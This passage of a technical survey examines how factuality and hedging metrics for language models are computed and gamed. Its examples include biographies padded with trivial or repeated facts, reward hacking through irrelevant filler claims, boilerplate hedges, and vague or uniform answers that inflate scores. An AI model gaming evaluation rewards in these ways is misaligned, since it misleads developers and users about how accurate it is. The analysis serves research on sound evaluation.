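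Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, deliberately gamed factual precision scores. They note that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. To test such tricks, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the much older GPT-2 to write biographies full of either trivial or repeated facts. They then scored the biographies with and without Core, a filter they designed to remove such claims.

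| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2's trivial biographies scored higher than Mistral's ordinary ones on both measures. SAFE's relevance step probably did little to stop this, because a statement such as "she is a person" is about the right subject. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, perhaps because a model has to produce at least one true fact about someone before it can repeat it. These models were trained on examples written to game the score, so the experiment shows that the scores can be gamed but doesn't measure how often ordinary training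 leads to this.

Core filters the claims after a program has extracted them and before anyone checks them. It never keeps two claims if one implies the other, which removes paraphrases. It also gives each claim c a weight for how informative it is:

w(c) = the smallest value of −log P(c | h)

Here h stands for each of several statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A claim's weight is −log 1, or 0, if one of these statements makes it certain, and about 4.6 if it would still have only a 1% chance of being true. Core then selects the compatible set of claims with the highest total weight, and only those claims count towards precision.

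The weights also lower the score of a model that guesses by naming every alternative. If the model writes that a coin lands both heads and tails, ordinary precision gives credit for whichever half is right. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the answer scores zero.

However, the filter lowered the SAFE score of ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%. It can also give a high weight to an informative but irrelevant claim, such as a detailed finding about liver disease in the coffee example, where the user asked about blood pressure. Jiang and colleagues allow for this with an optional step that sets a claim's weight to zero if a language model classifies the sentence it came from as irrelevant.

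Text that contains no facts has raised scores on some automatic measures. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six measures that compare a summary with its source document. They looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and built the phrase "the document discusses" from them. On four of the six measures, stock phrases like this one scored over 0.2 points higher on their own than real summaries. Adding such a phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting its factual errors.

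These measures differ from FActScore and its successors, which split an answer into claims first. The weakness was also specific to certain kinds of model. The four measures relied on models trained for entailment or fact-checking. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o mini, a general model, to judge the summaries, its scores hardly changed. But it sometimes relied on knowledge from its training instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it rated the unsupported summary above the supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

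### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Training a model to raise precision can teach it to write less. More accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so a model that learns from pairs of answers can learn brevity instead of accuracy. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues used only pairs of similar length. They also trained a model by reinforcement learning, which raised the opposite problem. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

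Their reward tries to prevent both problems:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × J

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. The weights of the last two terms are λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

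Adding 1 to the denominator also discourages very short answers, since one true claim scores 1/2 and ten score 10/11. It does not discourage filler. In the example with 12 supported claims out of 28, adding twelve filler claims would raise the first term from 12/29, or 0.41, to 24/41, or 0.59. The main version of the reward sets μ to 0.1, so the model would still gain even if the padded answer lost the judge's approval. Filler raises the score less for a more accurate model. After training, the main model averaged 29.0 supported claims out of about 40, so twelve filler claims would add less than 0.07 to the first term. The relevance term may therefore be weakest early in training, when the model makes the most errors.

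Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, with different combinations of the three terms. The table gives averages over six long-answer benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward terms | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
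| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail without relevance gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that those answers contained general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term to a reward for precision alone raised the win rate by almost 11 points and lowered precision by only 1.6. The last row shows that a large weight on detail can still bring the problem back.

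Judge models often prefer longer answers, but that can't explain the low win rate of the second trained model, whose answers contained more claims than those of the model trained on precision alone. The 54.4% win rate is harder to interpret because the relevance term rewards the model for producing answers that a judge prefers to its original ones, which is almost what the win rate measures. Chen and colleagues used different judges, Llama 3.1 8B in training and GPT-4o in the evaluation, which makes it less likely that the model merely learned one judge's preferences. But they used VeriScore, in separate implementations, for both the training reward and the final precision scores, and no human checked the claims.

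### Comparing five training methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues reproduced Chen and colleagues' method, which they call FactGRPO, along with four others:

- FLAME trains on pairs of answers and favours the one with higher precision.
- FactAlign labels answers as desirable if their SAFE F1@100 exceeds the model's own average, and also labels individual sentences.
- KnowRL rewards correct short answers, the right format and factual reasoning, and prefers a refusal to a wrong answer.
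- FAITH first estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, then rewards it according to that estimate.

Amatya and colleagues began by rebuilding each method as its developers had described it, and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. They reproduced FLAME's gain in precision, but not the claim that it made answers no less helpful. FLAME's answers won 37.7% of comparisons with those from standard training, while the published figure was 51.2%. FactAlign's released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points, but when they trained a smaller model without part of the original data, its score fell by 2.6 points.

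KnowRL's released model reproduced its published gain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but only because the score excludes refusals. Of the 500 questions in the test, the starting model answered 449 and got 9 right, an accuracy of 2.00%. The trained model answered only 35 and got 2 right, an accuracy of 5.71%.

For a fairer comparison, the team then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods, keeping the original weights fixed and training only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. The tests covered short questions and two kinds of long answer, biographies and responses to fact-seeking instructions from the Alpaca-Fact set. The team scored the long answers with VeriScore, then used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims. The table shows the biography results.

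| Method | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after filter | F1@20 after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

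No method brought a substantial gain on any of the four test sets, and only two improvements over the original model were statistically significant, both on biographies after the relevance filter. FactGRPO raised F1@20 by 0.017, a gain that is no longer significant if K is 23 instead of 20. FAITH raised filtered precision by 8.9 points, but only by cutting the average length of its biographies from 274 words to 3.

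FAITH's reward does not seem to have caused this collapse. The answers had already shrunk to three words after supervised fine-tuning on short reference answers, and reinforcement learning left them at that length. FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact also depended heavily on how answers without any claims were treated. It was 10.1% when those answers scored zero and 78.1% when the team left them out.

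Leaving out refusals had a smaller effect on FLAME in the shared test. On SimpleQA, FLAME declined 85.1% of questions, up from 81.2% for the original model. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but its accuracy on all questions fell slightly, from 3.4% to 3.2%.

### Whether the training caused the filler

Amatya and colleagues found at least one filler claim in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and biographies with more filler earned a higher reward on average. In a first run, which left out the relevance term by mistake, the model was asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin. It wrote that it might not have any information about him, then described the Shaolin Temple in China. This answer scored 0.84 on the precision term. Even with the relevance term in place, failing the judge's check would have lowered its reward by only 0.1.

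Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. The reward clearly favors filler, but their data don't show that training made it more common. Among the methods that wrote long answers, FactGRPO had the lowest share of biographies with filler, at 36%, and the highest share was 46%. The relevance filter lowered FactGRPO's precision on biographies by about 4 points, compared with 7 for the original model. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO lost 15 points and the original model lost 13. The original model evidently produced filler already, and the reward did little to discourage it.

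The filler figures may also be too high. Two of the paper's authors independently labelled the same 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the filter's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels. Because the filter removed many relevant claims, Amatya and colleagues treat the fall of 4 to 15 points in precision as an upper bound. The sample contained equal numbers of claims with each combination of labels, so these percentages don't give the error rate across all claims.

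The same audit suggests that VeriScore underestimates precision. The annotators confirmed 97% of the claims it accepted, but only 65% of those it rejected. They also agreed that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Elsewhere the team found that VeriScore had counted bare song titles as supported claims, and had twice counted the statement that a woman was a community leader because one copy contained a typo.

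Evaluation choices changed the scores more than any training method did. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the original model's precision from 35.1% to 14.0%. Raising K from 5 to 29 lowered its F1@K from 0.442 to 0.331 on identical answers. Even with the same settings, two runs extracted the same list of claims from fewer than half of the answers. A difference of one or two points between methods therefore means little unless the same evaluation scored both.

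### Why the reproduction does not settle Chen and colleagues' claims

Chen and colleagues report that with FactGRPO, biography precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% and the number of supported claims rose from 10.3 to 14.8. In Amatya and colleagues' first FactGRPO run, precision rose by only 1.1 points and the number of supported claims fell. In a second run with the full reward, precision was slightly below the original model's.

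The second team trained for only 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, and updated only an adapter, whereas Chen and colleagues updated all the weights. The average reward barely rose, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, so this run can't show what happens to answers when the reward rises a lot. The evaluations also differed, since the same original model scored 35.8% on biographies in one and 25.9% in the other.

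The limits apply to the other four methods too. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, on one small model, and had to replace some data and reward models that the developers had not released. Their results are good evidence that the published gains do not carry over easily to a modest budget, but the methods might help more with a larger model or longer training.

The reproduction raises the question of how many of the extra supported claims in the original experiment were relevant. Chen and colleagues' win rates don't answer it, because they compare whole answers and do not count filler. A direct test would apply a relevance filter to answers from a fully trained FactGRPO model and have people check a sample of the labels.

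### How to treat irrelevant claims

An evaluator who finds filler can leave it out of the calculation or count it as a failure. In the worked example, leaving out the twelve filler claims returns F1@20 to 0.50, so padding has no effect on the score. Counting them as failures gives 12 successes out of 40 claims and lowers F1@20 to 0.40. The human version of FActScore counted filler as a failure.

The second rule is a stronger deterrent, but it depends more on the filter's quality. If the filter often rejects relevant claims, as it did in the audit, a model trained under this rule would lose reward for useful detail and could learn to give narrower answers. Leaving out the rejected claims does less harm when the filter is wrong, although the model still gets no credit for the relevant ones.

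## Counting hedges and checking them against uncertainty

Hedges can help a reader decide which claims to check, provided the model attaches them to the claims where its confidence is lowest. An overall accuracy figure, such as 80% of claims being true, doesn't help with this. Rewarding a model for the number of hedges it uses encourages boilerplate, because the count ignores where they are placed. A judge model that gives hedged answers lower scores discourages hedges even where they belong.

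### Word lists and hedge counters

The simplest way to count hedges is with a word list. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) counted the words in each answer that appeared on an existing list of hedge words, and called the total "in-dialogue uncertainty". They wanted to know whether models hedge more when unsure, even without being asked to. They tested Meta's Llama 2 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

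The hedge count barely separated wrong answers from right ones, with an average AUROC of 0.53. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher count than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The count was more useful for spotting questions that have no answer, and a threshold on it picked out about half of them. Answers to such questions tend to discuss what nobody knows, so the hedge words may reflect the subject as much as the model's own uncertainty.

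Counting hedges with a word list also produces errors. "May" can be a month, and "caffeine may raise blood pressure" can be a confident statement that it does so in some people but not others. A sentence such as "I'd check that date" expresses doubt without any of the usual words.

A more recent audit uses a similar counter to look for too few hedges. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash search for types of contested questions that GPT-4o mini, an older, smaller OpenAI model, tends to answer without hedging. Their examples include whether seed oils cause systemic inflammation and why Bronze Age societies collapsed. Gemini could not tell GPT-4o mini to sound certain. A program then searched each answer for hedging markers and classed it as unhedged only if it found none.

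Gemini reported a kind of question if a statistical test indicated that more than 33% of the answers to it were unhedged. Madras and colleagues reason that a well-calibrated model should hedge on contested topics at least 67% of the time, but they cite no data for that figure. With 600 questions per run, their search method reported an average of 12.0 kinds of question, and a separate agent confirmed 11.7 of them by testing each with 100 new questions. Asking GPT-4o mini to describe its own habits was evidently much less reliable, producing 7.5 reports per run, of which fewer than one was confirmed.

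GPT-4o mini therefore leaves some contested topics unhedged, but the result is weaker than it may sound. A report can be confirmed even if the model hedges on that subject more often than not, because 42 unhedged answers out of 100 would be statistically significant against a baseline of 33%. Gemini also chose which topics to treat as contested. If the evidence on one of them is good, an unhedged answer is correct but counts as overconfident.

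The counter also classes a whole answer as hedged if it contains one "perhaps" in a side remark, even if its main claim is far too bold. A developer could bring the unhedged rate to zero on every topic by adding a one-sentence disclaimer to each answer. The audit's hedging task would not catch this because it checks only for too few hedges.

### Two models with the same count

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and each hedges 30 answers. One hedges exactly the answers it gets wrong. The other hedges at random, so on average its hedges fall on 21 right answers and 9 wrong ones.

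| | Hedges its errors | Hedges at random |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 70 |
| Hedged answers | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Unhedged answers that are right | 70 of 70 (100%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| AUROC of hedging | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reader can rely on every plain statement from the model that hedges its errors. The other model's plain statements are no more reliable than its hedged ones, since 21 of its 30 hedged answers are also right. Both models hedge 30 answers and leave 70% unhedged, so neither figure can distinguish them. AUROC can distinguish them, but calculating it requires knowing which answers are right. Tomani and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.53, which is close to the score for random hedging.

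Suppose a developer gives a model one point for a right answer and a bonus of 0.1 for any answer with a hedge, right or wrong. The model then scores highest by hedging every answer, and adding "I may be mistaken" to each one would be enough. Adding the same sentence to every answer doesn't change an AUROC based on the number of hedge words, because the answers keep their order. This test therefore neither rewards nor discourages boilerplate.

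### Judge models that mark hedged answers down

If a judge model penalizes expressions of doubt, the model it grades can score better by dropping its hedges without becoming more accurate. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested for this penalty with a benchmark called EMBER.

Part of EMBER consists of 2,000 answers to factual questions, half written by GPT-4 and half by New Bing, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. Each answer has a plain version, a version with a phrase of certainty such as "I am confident that", and a version with a phrase of doubt such as "I'm not sure, but". GPT-4o inserted the phrases, using the 20 of each kind that are most common in language model output, and people checked and refined the results. The judge sees the question, the correct answer and one version, and decides whether that version is right. The added phrase should not affect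 the verdict, because it does not change what the answer claims.

The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4's answers as correct. It covers 844 right answers and 156 wrong ones, each in a plain version and a version that expresses doubt.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
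| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Llama 3 8B rejected about half of the correct answers when they contained a hedge. For GPT-4o, the most capable judge in the test, hedges lowered the acceptance rate for correct answers by 19 percentage points. The drop was only 6.6 points on New Bing's answers, so the size of the effect depends on the answers being judged.

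These figures make it possible to work out what a model would gain from hedging if the judge's verdict were its reward. Let p be the chance that the answer is right. With GPT-4o as the judge, the expected rewards are

plain: 0.927p + 0.179(1 − p)

hedged: 0.737p + 0.114(1 − p)

The plain version scores higher for every value of p, the model's chance of being right. At 50%, a plain statement would score 0.55 and a hedged one 0.43, so training against this judge would favour dropping the hedge however uncertain the model was. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the hedged version scores 2 to 3 points higher at every value of p, so training would favour hedging everything. That effect is small and did not fully recur on New Bing's answers. EMBER tested judges but did not train models on their verdicts, so this calculation shows only what training would reward, not how a trained model would behave.

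EMBER also contains 823 pairs in which one answer follows an instruction correctly and the other does not. All five judges, including GPT-4 Turbo, chose the correct answer less often when only that answer was hedged than when neither was. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly below chance. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 96.2% when only the wrong answer was hedged. When both were hedged, it was 93.1%, almost the same as when neither was.

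The judges did not favour expressions of certainty either. GPT-4o chose the right answer 90.9% of the time when only that answer contained a phrase of certainty, which is also below the figure for plain answers. A model trained on such verdicts would learn to leave out both "certainly" and "probably". Readers may still take its flat statements as confident, because the wording gives them no reason to doubt.

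In another comparison, Llama 3 70B chose between answers by GPT-4o and by the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the team added phrases of doubt to them. Some of this drop may be reasonable, because when both answers are right, it makes sense to prefer the one without a needless "I'm not sure". The 823 pairs are better evidence of bias because only one answer in each pair was right.

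People did not show the same bias when they marked factual answers. Nine annotators, three for each version, marked 100 answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain and confident versions and 87.0% on the doubtful ones. But they had the correct answer in front of them, so the result may not hold for people who compare two answers without an answer key, as visitors to a public leaderboard do.

Larger judges were generally less sensitive to these phrases, but GPT-4o was much more sensitive than GPT-4 Turbo on factual answers. Changing the judges' prompts reduced the problem somewhat but did not solve it. All five judges have since been superseded, so the figures are evidence that the bias existed but don't measure its strength in current models. Anyone using a newer judge can easily repeat the basic test by adding "I'm not sure, but" to answers it has already marked and counting how many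 verdicts change.

### Penalising hedges on purpose

Developers sometimes have good reason to discourage hedges. A model describing a photograph can avoid being wrong about the colour of a car by writing "a red or brown car". If the car is plainly red, the hedge hides the model's failure to identify the colour, and a judge that checks only for false statements may not penalise it.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) deals with this problem in training a model to write long image captions. A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the model's caption with a reference caption, lists the differences and checks each one against the image. In one version of the reward, the score is

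R = 1 − E / (W × D)

where D is the number of differences, E is the total weight of the model's errors, and W is the weight of the most serious kind of error. The judge's instructions treat "A or B" and "possibly A" as errors when the image clearly shows A. When the image is truly unclear, a hedge may be acceptable.

The training also applies a separate penalty for hedging:

R ← R × exp(−c × max(0, n − f))

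Here n is the number of hedges in the caption and f is the number allowed without penalty, which is one for every full 90 words. The constant c is 0.1. A program finds the hedges by matching patterns, including "possibly", "appears", "approximately", "hard to tell" and "X or Y" when X and Y are visual details.

Suppose a caption of 180 words contains seven hedges and has a reward of 0.80 before the penalty. The first two hedges are exempt, so the penalty applies to five. It multiplies the reward by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, which lowers it to 0.49. A less accurate caption with a reward of 0.60 and no more than two hedges would rank higher.

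The penalty discourages systematic hedging, but it can also encourage guessing. Suppose the judge lists ten differences, the caption is otherwise perfect, and the model has used up its free hedges but is unsure about one more detail. Another hedge would multiply the reward by 0.905, a loss of about 0.095, even if the image is unclear. Stating the detail plainly would lower the reward by 0.1 if it was a serious error and would not lower it if it was right. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than hedging unless the guess is at least 95% likely to be wrong.

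The model could also leave the detail out. With the default weights, the penalty for an omission that the judge rates as a medium error would be about 0.08. Guessing would then be the best choice if the guess had less than a 78% chance of being wrong, and omitting the detail would be best above that. Once no unpenalized hedges remain, an honest "possibly" is never the best choice in this example.

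The pattern matching creates two further loopholes. A longer caption can contain more hedges without penalty, so the seven in the example would be penalised less in a caption of 270 words. A model could also express doubt in words that the program doesn't recognise, which *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges as a possible form of reward hacking. The judge might still catch such phrases, because it processes both the caption and the image.

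The main experiments in *ClaimDiff-RL* compare whole rewards, so their results can't be attributed to the penalty. The paper includes a separate ablation, a comparison that isolates the penalty. The team chose the penalty constant so that one extra hedge would cause a visible but recoverable loss, and did not tune it separately.

The method also depends on having a reference to check hedges against. Evaluators can often tell from an image whether a hedge was needed. For a factual question, they may not know the answer, and even a correct answer doesn't show whether the model had reason to be unsure.

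### Comparing how certain an answer sounds with how consistent it is

An evaluator can look for signs of uncertainty by asking a model for the date of the same event many times. If the model gives a different date each time, stating any one of them without a hedge overstates how settled its answer is. If it always gives the same date, a hedge is harder to justify.

Tomani and colleagues tested one way to measure this, called semantic entropy. A program samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. With C groups, the calculation is

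semantic entropy ≈ −(1/C) × Σ log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. If all the answers mean the same, the result is close to zero, and it rises as the model spreads its probability over more meanings.

For Llama 2 models trained with human feedback, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.69. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, it reached 0.85, while the hedge count for the same models scored 0.51. The models' answers varied more when they were wrong, so at least some of the information needed for useful hedging was available, but their wording hardly reflected it.

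In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed a measure that compares the two directly, which they called faithful response uncertainty. Each claim gets a score for decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give the claim on the strength of the wording alone. It also gets a score for confidence, based on how rarely the model's other sampled answers contradict it. The measure is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

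with the average taken over the claims in the answer.

Suppose a model is asked 20 times when a bridge opened, and 12 of its answers agree on 1932, so its confidence in that date is 0.6. If the model writes "It opened in 1932", with a decisiveness of 1, its faithfulness is 0.6. "It probably opened in 1932" might have a decisiveness of 0.7, which gives a faithfulness of 0.9. A heavily hedged sentence with a decisiveness of 0.3 would score 0.7. The measure therefore penalises both too little hedging and too much.

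Suppose the two models with 30 hedges each always give the same answer to the 70 questions they get right, so their confidence on those is 1. On the other 30, the answer they give has a confidence of 0.4. Assume also that a plain answer has a decisiveness of 1 and a hedged one 0.5. The table compares these models with one that never hedges and one that always does. The last column gives the group of 70 stable questions the same weight as the group of 30 unstable ones.

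| Strategy | Hedges | Average over all questions | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges the 30 unstable answers | 30 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Hedges 30 at random | 30 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Never hedges | 0 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Hedges everything | 100 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Unlike the hedge count, faithfulness clearly separates the two models. But the simple average is flawed, because a model that never hedges scores 0.82 only by being consistent on most of the questions. With equal weights, all three strategies that ignore the model's uncertainty score the same, and only hedging in the right places scores higher. An evaluator should therefore report results at each level of confidence, not just one average.

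Yona and colleagues found that current models did poorly on this measure. *MetaFaith*, a larger study from 2025, reached a similar conclusion. Ordinary prompts that ask for hedges helped little, while prompts that encourage a model to reflect on its own uncertainty helped more. The study also found that methods for matching confidence to correctness can reduce faithfulness. This can happen because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time should sound doubtful to match its correctness, but certain to be faithful.

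Faithful uncertainty tuning, which Eikema and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the wording instead of relying on a prompt. The method samples a model's answers, adds hedges that match how often the answers agree, and fine-tunes the model on the result. It requires no correct answers, which makes it cheap to apply to new subjects, but it also means that the training cannot correct a mistake the model makes consistently. (Asking a model for a percentage instead of a phrase raises questions about scoring rules, which the next section covers.)

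### How a model could score well on faithfulness and still mislead

A model can be consistent because it has learned an error thoroughly. If it gives 1932 in all 20 answers but the bridge opened in 1937, "It opened in 1932" is still perfectly faithful. Tests by Tomani and colleagues suggest that this problem is serious for some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, no measure of uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, so even hedges that perfectly matched the model's consistency would have been a poor guide to which answers to trust.

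Training could exploit the same weakness by making answers more uniform. Faithfulness rises when the wording becomes more doubtful to match varied answers, but also when the answers become less varied to match confident wording. Tomani and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made Llama 2's answers less diverse and its predictions more confident. That training did not target faithfulness, and the remaining variation still helped to identify errors. But a developer who used faithfulness as a reward could get the same loss of variety and mistake it for better hedging. Measuring consistency on saved answers from the original model would stop uniform answers from raising the score, as long as the new model's answers stayed close to the old ones.

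A model can also raise its score by hedging every answer moderately. If confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a model that always sounded certain would average 0.50. A model that gave every answer the same moderate hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would average 0.75, because its decisiveness would never differ from its confidence by more than 0.5. It would score 25 points higher without distinguishing any answer from another. Checking whether decisiveness rises with confidence would expose this, since decisiveness would stay the same at every level of confidence.

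Vague answers could have a similar effect. Twenty different years contradict one another, but "in the first half of the twentieth century" may agree with nearly all of them. A model that switched to the vaguer claim could state it firmly and score well. Sometimes the vaguer claim is the best answer available, and a user might prefer it to a doubtful year. But if the user needs the year, the model has improved its score by answering an easier question, so an evaluator also needs to measure how specific the answers are.

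Decisiveness also has to be judged, and if a model does the judging, a policy trained against it could learn phrases that the model scores as doubtful but people read as confident. This is worth testing because, in the EMBER results, small changes in wording changed judges' verdicts but barely changed people's.

For these reasons, faithfulness works best alongside a direct check of accuracy. On questions with known answers, an evaluator can compare how often hedged and unhedged answers are right, as in the example of the two models. This would catch consistent errors, which faithfulness misses. Faithfulness can still help on questions without known answers, because it needs only the model's own answers.

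### When the same caution on every answer is justified

In medicine, a warning on every answer may be good policy even though it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, because whether a claim is worth checking depends on the harm an error would do as well as the chance of one. Suppose that checking an answer takes one unit of effort, and that 98% of a model's unhedged answers are right. If acting on a wrong answer does harm equivalent to 10 units of effort, as it might with a trivia question, the expected loss from not checking is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2, so checking isn't worth the effort. If the answer is a drug dose and an error does 1,000 units of harm, the expected loss is 20, so the user should check every dose, including those the model states with complete confidence.

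Consistency also misses some of the risk. A model may give the same standard dose every time because it has learned it correctly, but that dose may be dangerous for a patient with kidney disease. Asking the question 20 times won't reveal whether the standard dose is safe for this patient. Adding a warning would lower the model's faithfulness score. If an answer has a confidence of 1 and the warning lowers its decisiveness to 0.5, its score falls to 0.5. Training on this measure alone could therefore remove warnings that protect people.

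Uniform caution doesn't help users decide what to check first, and they may stop noticing a warning that appears on every answer. Participants in the trust experiment by Ding and colleagues rarely looked at the links, so people may not act on a general invitation to check. Some medical advice also needs to be blunt. Someone with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance, and adding "perhaps" to that advice could cause a dangerous delay.

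A product can keep both kinds of caution by separating them. A standing notice can explain that the assistant hasn't examined the user and that a pharmacist should confirm any dose. Hedges in the answer can then mark the claims where the evidence is weak or the model is unsure. In the coffee example, "probably" belongs with the claim about people who drink coffee every day, while advice to ask a doctor about existing heart disease belongs in a notice.

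An evaluator should also measure standing notices separately from hedges. If the hedge count includes notices, a company can raise its score by printing one when the measure rewards hedging, or by deleting a useful warning when it penalizes excessive hedging. Leaving notices out of the count avoids both incentives, and a separate test can establish whether users read and follow them.

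## Scoring abstention and stated confidence

A model that is unsure can decline to answer, or it can attach a number to its answer, such as "60% sure". Whether training encourages either depends on how they are scored. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess is the better choice even when it is unlikely to be right. Giving credit for abstention or penalising errors removes the incentive to guess, but a model can then score well by answering very few questions.

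### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, its expected scores are

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstain: 0

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that picks a stranger's birthday at random can expect 1/365 of a point. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response to a question that has a right answer and a finite number of possible answers, because at least one of those answers has a positive probability of being right.

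Kalai and colleagues compare two models with the same knowledge, one that abstains when unsure and one that always guesses. The second scores higher on every test that gives no credit for abstaining, as was the case for nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined. The tenth, WildBench, uses a judge model to score answers out of ten. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with factual errors, so a guess may score higher than an abstention there too. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing.

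The proof identifies the response that scores best, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmarks. Some errors arise before post-training, and Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound for them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Human raters may also prefer a confident answer to a refusal. Grading affects behaviour most directly in reinforcement learning that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, because the grading scheme is then the reward.

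### Setting a threshold with a penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Answering has a positive expected score when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. A model therefore gains by answering only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

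Some school and university entrance exams have penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates know the rule in advance, and Kalai and colleagues consider it essential that models are told it too. If the confidence threshold for answering is hidden, a cautious model will score best under some penalties and a bold one under others. If the threshold is stated, one model could in principle score best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers.

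The same reasoning works for any three rewards. If a right answer earns a, an abstention b and a wrong answer c, answering pays when

p > (b − c) / (a − c)

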